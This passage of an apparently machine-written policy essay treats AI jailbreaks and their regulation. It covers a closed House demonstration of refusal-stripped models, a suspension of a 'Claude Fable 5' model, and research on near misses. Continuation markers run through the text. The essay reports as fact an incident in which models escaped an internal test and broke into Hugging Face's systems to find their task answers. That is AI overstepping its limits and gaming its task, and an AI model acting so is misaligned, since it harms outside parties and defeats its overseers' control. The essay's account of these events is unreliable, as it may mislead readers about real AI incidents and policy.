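Of the four proposals, only Hassan's ideas are closely tied to a jailbreak demonstration. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the first proposal to a break-in by OpenAI's own models. The third, described in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), would cover hacking incidents whether or not anyone had jailbroken the agent.

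The GAO test therefore had a sponsor and several ready proposals, but no American official had a power over chatbots comparable to the power to recall cars. When the government wanted Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June, it used export controls. The Jeep and voting-machine cases suggest that Hassan will find it easier to hold hearings, or to get agencies to use their existing powers, than to pass a general law.

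The test also differs from an oil spill because the senator who asked for it already wanted legislation. The hearings therefore don't clearly show how much influence the test had. She might well have held hearings on AI without it, though probably with less striking material.

### A demonstration behind closed doors

In April 2026, researchers from a counterterrorism centre backed by the Department of Homeland Security let members of the House of Representatives question "jailbroken" AI models in a closed session. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member, Gabe Evans, said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

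Garbarino's question made the danger personal for everyone in the room, but the account does not mention a check like the GAO's of whether the answers would work.

The word "jailbroken" was also misleading, because someone had altered these models to disable their ability to refuse, rather than using prompts to get around their rules. Users can alter open-weight models in this way. When the researchers asked for a plan to attack a public celebration, an ordinary chatbot refused, while an altered model gave instructions. A legislator who concluded that ChatGPT needs stricter safeguards would be focusing on the wrong product, because no rule about ChatGPT would affect an altered model on a private computer.

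Here too, some of the interest came before the demonstration. Representative August Pfluger, who called the session "really scary", had written to the GAO five weeks earlier about terrorists' use of AI, in a letter published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026).

Researchers can also design a test around a proposed law. In Canada, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested chatbots on six of the seven kinds of harm listed in a federal bill, Bill C-34. The rate of harmful responses ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to about two-thirds on the most permissive. This gives legislators evidence on the harms the bill lists and shows how much products differ, a comparison that a single shocking answer cannot provide. But such a test may miss dangers that the bill's drafters did not think of.

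### Whether publicity leads to the wrong rules

The legal scholar Kate Klonick argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) that dramatic AI failures lead regulators to the wrong remedies. She discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, in which its models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to their assigned task. This was a real break-in rather than a jailbreak demonstration, but her argument applies to both.

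OpenAI presented the incident as a result of how capable its models were. Klonick considers this partly an advertisement and uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products. Security specialists offered a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test and failed to contain the models properly.

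The two explanations call for different rules. If the problem is a machine that is too powerful, the government needs a way to switch it off. Two members of the House unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's announcement. But a kill switch comes too late if the problem is a careless company. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies test and contain their models, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to outsiders.

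Klonick also warns that bad rules are difficult to remove. Websites still show cookie notices years after people recognised that they achieve little, because companies have built systems to comply and few politicians want to reopen the subject. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, disputes the common belief that fast technological change requires equally fast lawmaking. It cites Cass Sunstein's warning that legislators who act out of fear can take the law in dangerous directions.

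The April session in the House shows how a demonstration can misdirect legislators, and the GAO test could do the same. The evidence points to weaknesses in how companies monitor whole conversations and how quickly they act on suspicious accounts. A reader who remembers only the bomb plots may instead want chatbots to refuse more questions about explosives, although the chatbots did refuse at first.

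However, the AI Kill Switch Act, Klonick's own example, would also require large AI companies to report safety incidents, which is first on Klonick's list of better rules. Publicity about a supposedly unstoppable machine helped put this useful but unglamorous measure before Congress, along with the kill switch.

Defenders of public demonstrations can reply that governments may not regulate at all without visible failures. General Motors took years to fix a flaw that the public had not heard about, while Fiat Chrysler recalled its cars three days after a public demonstration. Congress could not agree on oil-spill liability until a tanker ran aground. If governments wait for a calm moment to write good rules, they may not act until someone has used a jailbroken model in an attack.

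This reply gives good reason to think that demonstrations speed up regulation, but less reason to think that the rules will be good. Virginia had scheduled the end of its paperless voting machines before DEF CON invited hackers to attack them, so governments can sometimes plan ahead. Because of that plan, the board could respond to the publicity by speeding up a sensible policy instead of inventing one in six weeks. Legislators working on AI could prepare in the same way by agreeing on reporting duties and testing standards before the next alarming demonstration. If a kill switch is the only finished proposal when it happens, they will probably turn to that.

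## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government imposed export controls on it because officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone that evening. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

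Two jailbreak claims were circulating that week. Pliny the Liberator posted one publicly on X. Amazon researchers described the other in a report that very few outsiders have read, and that claim led to the suspension.

### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking to release to the public, so it gave Mythos 5 only to approved organisations in Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had much stronger safeguards and passed requests in dangerous areas, such as cybersecurity, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

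Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic, who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

On 10 June Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic disputed the claim, concluding that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous material. Anthropic was judging its own product using records that outsiders can't see, and the screenshots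 alone could not prove Pliny's claim.

At about the same time, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and they told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

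The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

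CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But the government treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the ban also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the only way to comply immediately was to cut off everyone, which officials had asked for earlier that day.

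### Which jailbreak moved the government

Press accounts differ about what alarmed officials. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's work prompted the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions both Amazon's report and a claim by another researcher, who may have been Pliny. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

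The evidence that Amazon's report prompted the directive is strong because both sides' accounts point to it, even though they disagreed about much else. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, wrote that the warning came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, a description that fits Amazon but not Pliny. Anthropic later wrote that the directive came after the government learned of Amazon's report. The other companies' calls may also have mattered, but what they told officials is not public.

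The public could easily confuse the two jailbreaks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on the widely read blog Schneier on Security, reported that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks. A reader's comment on 23 June credited Pliny, although reporters had identified Amazon's role ten days earlier.

The suspension is therefore poor evidence that viral jailbreaks lead governments to act. A chief executive told a cabinet member about Amazon's finding by phone, without going through the influencers and reporters who usually amplify a risk. Pliny's posts might have made officials more inclined to believe the call, but no published account shows this. Amazon was also a more credible source than Pliny because its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic gave it a financial reason to play the problem down.

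Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

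All three conditions that help a demonstration change policy were therefore present. The agency had a proposal ready, Jassy's call gave it influential support, and Lutnick could act without Congress.

### The administration's reasons

Sacks gave the administration's side on X that weekend. He said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) describes the government's concern that the models' hacking abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them". Sacks denied that earlier disputes with Anthropic had played a part and said the problem should be easy to resolve.

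A source familiar with the government's thinking objected to Anthropic's response as well as the jailbreak, telling Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the government would not have acted if the company had started on a fix or paused access.

The complaint has some merit. Anthropic had warned that the underlying model was dangerous, and only the safeguards made it acceptable to sell. When a trusted partner found a way around them, an official who believed Anthropic's warnings had good reason to ask what else the method could make the model do. Anthropic also had some knowledge of the government's concern. Amazon had told it about the finding, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, refers to a report that the company believed was the basis for the order.

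Ninety minutes is not enough time to train and test a new classifier, so Anthropic had little choice but to withdraw the model. Anthropic also wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the specific concern. Even if the company had guessed correctly which jailbreak officials meant, it could not have known what fix would satisfy them.

### What the Amazon report showed

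Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried on the exploit, at least eight including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

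Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had only gotten Fable 5 to answer requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. When the company made this argument on 12 June, administration officials insisted that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, but they have not published evidence for this.

Katie Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she said Anthropic was not paying her. She runs the security company Luta Security. She criticised the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, though she sits on one of its advisory committees.

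Amazon's researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* argues that the model did what people who defend software need every day when it found a flaw, fixed it and tested the fix. The paper denies that this was a bypass. Anthropic called it a minor bypass, which is more accurate because Fable 5 had at first refused to help.

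Moussouris argued more broadly that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She compared the order with the controls on "intrusion software" adopted in 2013 under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and sensitive technology. Those controls were so broad that they also covered people who report security flaws to one another. She was part of the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for such people.

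Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls on Fable 5. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good" compared with others they used. Moussouris acknowledged, however, that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter shows that many professionals opposed the controls but not that they had independently checked the evidence.

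Anthropic's tests show that the output in the report was ordinary. They are less informative about whether a more determined attacker could have used the same method to get something worse from Fable 5. Officials could reasonably worry about that on 12 June, and only further testing could settle the question. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government acted and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

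### The demand for safeguards that nobody can break

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. Wired reported that the government wanted Anthropic to rule out jailbreaks. Herrera and Nolan also cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass.

No developer knows how to build guardrails that block every jailbreak. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, there would be about a 99.3% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would work. Anthropic argued in its statement that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop companies from releasing new models.

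The government eventually accepted much less. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a way to judge which future jailbreaks were dangerous. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick described the negotiations as an effort to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

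Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic still expects people to find other jailbreaks, so officials had accepted a partial fix.

The patch also made the model less useful. It flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Fable 5 then hands them to Opus 4.8. This can affect many honest users. Suppose, for example, that 100 of every million coding requests are malicious, and that the classifier catches 99 of those but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each malicious one it caught.

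Moussouris had predicted that no meaningful fix was possible and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. The attempt did make it less useful, but she was wrong that no fix was possible if the aim was only to block one technique. In a later post, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and wrote that they also wasted computing power.

### Why the government treated GPT-5.6 Sol differently

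On 26 June, the day the government partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners. The Next Web (2026) reports that the government had approved each partner by name. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and objected to making this the normal procedure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

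OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, citing an executive order of 2 June that bars compulsory licensing of AI models and leaves companies to decide when to release them. Yet ten days after that order, Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get approval before offering Fable 5 to foreigners.

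The UK AI Security Institute had already found universal jailbreaks for Sol's cyber safeguards, often within hours. In *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, Kahn (2026) judged them at least as severe as the jailbreak that led to controls on Fable 5.

The institute's testers had more help than a real attacker would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need much longer. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of Fable 5's release.

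However, the institute's jailbreaks could unlock much more. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Those tests measured the model's ability rather than the strength of its safeguards, but the jailbreaks seemed to leave that ability intact. OpenAI found the same with the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10% at first and zero after OpenAI added defences against it.

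No official severity scores exist for either case, so the ratings in this table are estimates based on Anthropic's four criteria.

| Criterion | Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None or very low, since weaker models gave the same results | Probably substantial, since Sol was clearly better at attacks than GPT-5.5 |
| Breadth | Narrow | Universal within cybersecurity |
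| Ease of weaponisation | Easy to perform, but the output was of little use for an attack | Worked through long tasks, including developing exploits |
| Discoverability | High, because the method was simple and soon became public | Lower, because experts needed hours and inside information |

If Anthropic is right that the capability gain was zero, the Fable 5 jailbreak would get the lowest rating on the company's scale, regardless of its other scores. The Sol jailbreaks would rate higher, although OpenAI had blocked the specific ones the institute reported. Severity therefore does not explain why the government treated Fable 5 more harshly.

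Timing explains part of the difference. The institute tested Sol before its public release, so OpenAI could block the reported jailbreaks and the government could ask for a delay. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials heard from Amazon, so any restriction meant taking it away from people who were using it. But timing cannot explain all of the difference, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale after the institute had built a universal jailbreak for it.

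**The developers' own warnings** help to explain that case. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic had encouraged this view by describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. OpenAI, by contrast, rated Sol below the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale. If officials rely on such descriptions, they may treat a company that is frank about its model's dangers more strictly than one that plays them down. But Anthropic's warnings were about the underlying model's abilities, which Amazon's jailbreak had not unlocked.

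Anthropic's **relations with the government** were much worse. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had never applied to an American business. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would favour it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports stricter oversight of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility raised serious questions about its motives.

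Hostility may have made officials less willing to believe Anthropic when it called the jailbreak minor, but it is less convincing as the only cause. The same administration had not objected to Fable 5's launch, had approved most of the organisations Anthropic wanted to give access to Mythos, and also delayed OpenAI's release.

New procedures may also have helped OpenAI. The executive order had told agencies to develop a way to vet models before release, but they had barely begun when Fable 5 came out a week later. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that the government reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger its release because of similar worries about cybersecurity. By then officials had seen how disruptive it was to withdraw a model after launch.

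Timing and the new procedures are the best-supported of these explanations, because they fit what the government asked OpenAI to do. But the two cases differ in all four respects, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much each one mattered.

### Whether the suspension was proportionate

On 12 June officials had a credible warning about a very capable model and did not know how far the jailbreak could go. It would have been proportionate to ask for a pause of a few days while government testers tried to reproduce Amazon's findings on other models. The basic comparison was quick, and Anthropic reported the same evening that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do.

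Suppose officials thought there was a 20% chance that the jailbreak gave attackers a serious new capability. If an independent test detected 80% of serious jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 8% of the others, a negative result would have lowered that chance to about 5%. Officials could then have let Anthropic restore Fable 5 while the company worked on a fix.

The government instead imposed a sweeping order with no end date and kept Fable 5 under it for 18 days. Other models that could produce the same output remained on sale, so the order did little to keep that output from attackers. On the published evidence, this was an overreaction. That judgement could change if the government has better evidence than it has released, or if the other companies that called officials reported something more serious than Amazon did.

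Customers lost access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The immediate disruption was smaller than that figure suggests, because the model had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software also lost access to that model. Many American organisations regained it after two weeks, but Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for foreign partners when Fable 5 returned.

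The suspension may do more lasting harm outside the United States. A foreign company that builds a service on an American model now knows that it can lose access to the model in an evening, through no fault of its own. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to establish users' nationality.

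The order also left the law unclear. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. A person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would avoid crossing the White House, which may make them more careful about politics as well as safety.

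The suspension brought some improvements. Anthropic set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and safeguards. It also began drafting the severity criteria. OpenAI's staged release gave the government time to test Sol before the public could use it, which was far less disruptive than a recall.

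The government could probably have got most of this without taking Fable 5 offline. Anthropic had been giving officials early access to its models for nearly two years, and the executive order already called for more testing. The suspension may have sped up the work because Anthropic was preparing to go public and, as Bove points out, investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will.

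Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Warner also called on Congress to pass rules for testing and approving the most advanced models. Such a law could require officials to show a company the evidence against its model and to check whether weaker models can do the same thing. It could also let officials order a short pause in the meantime.

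## Why repeated or harmless exploits can breed complacency

The Fable 5 jailbreak was unusual because a government acted on it. After most jailbreaks, the developer blocks the prompt, nobody reports an attack, and someone jailbreaks the next release. People who have watched this happen since 2023 may decide that jailbreaks don't matter. Research on near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, suggests that people reach such conclusions too easily.

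### How good luck makes people less careful

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In the scenario, which they and Peter Madsen describe in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article, the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated because of time pressure. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could keep sending data because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost.

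Although the manager made the same decisions each time, participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one who lost the spacecraft.

The same article describes a simulation in which participants drove a rover on Mars. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on carried a 38% risk of disaster. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms undamaged. Of that group, 75% drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups knew the 40% figure, but those who had heard about the lucky escapes were more comfortable with it. Knowing the correct probability may therefore not be enough to make people careful.

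Experts make the same mistake. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people with information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, whether they were members of the general public or specialists in risk and natural disasters. A second study, on hurricane evacuation, varied the stated probability of damage and still found a strong effect. Lead researcher Robin Dillon said in a Newswise press release that people may acknowledge the role of chance yet come to see a good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

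How a near miss affects later decisions depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people made riskier choices when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

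Optimism may be part of the reason harmless exploits can breed complacency. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who were told about a harmless near miss became more optimistic in general and took fewer precautions. They were less careful than both people who had heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences and people who had heard nothing.

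These experiments mostly used imaginary situations, but real organisations show a similar pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses with no clear signs of serious danger.

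Repetition can make complacency worse. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept a fault it once considered unacceptable. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* found that foam had broken off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the missions for which it had images. NASA had come to treat this mainly as a maintenance problem. Then a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and seven astronauts died.

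### Two interpretations of the same jailbreak

When a hurricane changes course, people escape harm by luck. A jailbreak demonstration is different because hobbyists who jailbreak a model for fun usually don't intend to hurt anyone. It is still lucky if they find the weakness before someone dangerous does, but someone dangerous may already have found it.

Viewers can interpret the demonstration in either of the ways that Tinsley and colleagues compared.

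| | "It broke and nothing happened" | "It broke, and next time someone may use it" |
|---|---|---|
| What the viewer concludes | Jailbreaks are harmless, or other safeguards will cope | The safeguards failed, and only the finder's intentions prevented harm |
| Predicted response of a consumer | Keeps trusting the chatbot and checks less | Checks important answers and shares fewer secrets |
| Predicted response of a deployer | Leaves its system as it is | Limits what the system can do |
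| Predicted response of an official | Waits for an actual attack | Asks for an independent test |

A typical jailbreak screenshot shows no victim, so people are more likely to find it reassuring than to see it as a near disaster. The GAO's November 2026 report made the danger easier to see because it described attack plans with specific targets in American cities. But even a frightening account may only undo the false comfort of earlier harmless exploits, leaving people little more careful than if they had never heard of those exploits.

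People on social media see both interpretations at once. Dillon says in *Close encounters* that researchers still need to find out which one prevails when people who interpret their near misses differently share their experiences.

However, a near miss can evidently leave people more careful than a false alarm does, and sometimes more careful than no incident at all. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013) found that a previous near miss made people choose safer options in computer security when the options were described in terms of gains. In a second experiment, which described every outcome as a loss, people chose safe options most often after an attack that had destroyed data, less often after a near miss, and least often after a false alarm.

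The alarm from a near miss also fades. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) examined reactions to failed terrorist attacks in a field study and two experiments. As time passed, people thought a failed attack had been further from succeeding, which partly explained why they worried less about similar attacks. Their concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly, and new attempts revived it.

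If jailbreaks work the same way, a person could forget last year's bomb-recipe screenshot and still be uneasy about AI.

### False alarms

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that never arrives, unlike a near miss, in which the danger was real. A jailbreak can cause a false alarm if the screenshot is fake, or if a commentator predicts a wave of attacks that doesn't follow. Field evidence is mixed on the common assumption that repeated false alarms make the public stop listening.

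In July 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast less than two months later. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. The study covered a single false alarm, so it provides little evidence about the effect of repeated ones.

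Tornado warnings are a harder test, because about three-quarters of American ones are false alarms. In a 2009 paper, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

Surveys of residents have produced conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though the actual number of false alarms in a county did not predict how many residents thought there had been. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such link. People who thought false alarms were common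 were more likely to say they would take shelter.

The casualty study has the advantage of measuring deaths instead of survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that its model missed. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms sometimes make people less likely to respond, but that most people keep heeding warnings for longer than the fable implies.

Jailbreak warnings may lose credibility faster than tornado warnings, which come from one official source, call for easy precautions lasting less than an hour, and then expire. Hobbyists, security companies and campaigners all issue jailbreak warnings, often without any advice. These warnings have no end date, so people can't tell whether the danger has passed or nobody has exploited the weakness yet.

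### Habituation, quick patches and jokes

People respond less to even accurate warnings after repeated exposure, an effect called habituation. In a 2018 study of computer security warnings, Anthony Vance and colleagues measured brain activity and eye movements over a working week and found that attention to the warnings declined each day but partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed permission warnings on their phones. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

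Reports of jailbreaks are similarly repetitive. The model is new, but the screenshot and the developer's reply look much like the last ones. A different kind of event, such as the withdrawal of a whole model, may regain attention when another screenshot would not.

A quick patch adds reassurance because the problem seems resolved and the developer seems in control, which is partly true. But a patch for one prompt may hardly reduce the risk. Suppose ten different jailbreaks would work on a model, and attackers have an independent 20% chance of finding each one in a given week. They have about an 89% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the developer blocks one of the ten, that chance falls only to about 87% (1 − 0.8⁹).

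A patch that blocks a whole family of techniques would do much more than one that blocks a single exploit, but the public usually hears only that the company has fixed the problem.

Jokes can make a jailbreak seem harmless even before anyone patches it. Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren argued in 2010 that people laugh when something seems wrong and acceptable at the same time. A parcel company's chatbot that writes a rude poem about its owner fits this description. Laughing at that failure is reasonable, but it may also lead people to think of jailbreaks as comedy.

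Two studies of humorous messages, neither involving AI, give some support to this worry. In a 2007 experiment by Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne, people paid close attention to funny messages about social issues but tended to dismiss them as jokes. McGraw, Julie Schiro and Philip Fernbach found in 2015 that humorous appeals could make people less motivated to solve a problem, apparently because they made the problem seem less important.

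A joke can also spread knowledge of a flaw to people who would never read a security report. After people joked about Chipotle's ordering bot, one developer built a tool to exploit it. Chipotle quickly blocked the tool, so the company was not complacent even though customers were amused.

### Whether people have stopped paying attention

If the public has become used to jailbreaks, a new one should receive less coverage or cause less concern than a similar one did in 2023. Nobody appears to have measured this. The large collections of news articles by Allaham and colleagues and by Kim and Jung end in 2024 and sort articles by topic, so they can't show how coverage changed from one jailbreak to the next.

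A simple count of articles would also mislead. Suppose a release in 2024 led to 2,000 articles, 40 of which mentioned a jailbreak, and a release in 2026 led to 8,000 articles, 80 of which did. The number of articles mentioning a jailbreak would have doubled, but their share would have fallen from 2% to 1%. Researchers would need to compare jailbreaks of similar severity and report both the number and the share.

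General concern about AI has persisted. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. This resembles the terrorism research, in which worry about the broader threat outlasted worry about a particular kind of attack. But people also worry about things such as jobs and misinformation, so these figures don't measure concern about jailbreaks specifically.

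Officials, at least, were not indifferent to Amazon's report on Fable 5, the closed demonstration in the House or the GAO's test. All three warnings came from sources with some authority. Officials may have become used to hobbyists' posts while still listening to a large company or a government investigator.

### When calm is justified

People may be right to ignore most jailbreaks. If the output is a rude poem or a recipe that anyone can find online, ignoring it saves time. A drop in concern could mean that people have learned to tell minor jailbreaks from serious ones rather than become complacent.

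Judging whether someone is complacent requires knowing which jailbreaks they ignore, not just how many. Suppose 10 out of 100 jailbreaks are serious and the rest are minor. One official ignores 90 at random and can expect to miss nine of the serious ones. Another also ignores 90, but only two of those are serious. The two officials look equally relaxed, but the first is complacent and the second is mostly well calibrated. Researchers could distinguish them by testing whether each official's concern rises when an independent assessment finds a large capability gain.

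Whether calm is justified after an exploit depends on why no harm occurred. It is justified if specialists tested the output and found it useless, or if other safeguards reliably stopped people from using it. It is much less justified if the only reason was that the finder didn't want to do harm, because the next finder might. People who see only a screenshot and no reported victims can't tell which of these reasons applies.

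A record without harm is still evidence. The rover's drivers already knew the chance of failure, so the earlier escapes should not have reassured them. Nobody knows what share of public jailbreaks leads to serious harm, so each harmless one is a reason to lower the estimate a little. A standard formula shows by how much. If *p* is the chance that a jailbreak leads to serious harm and *n* is the number of jailbreaks, the probability that none of them does so is:

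(1 − *p*)ⁿ

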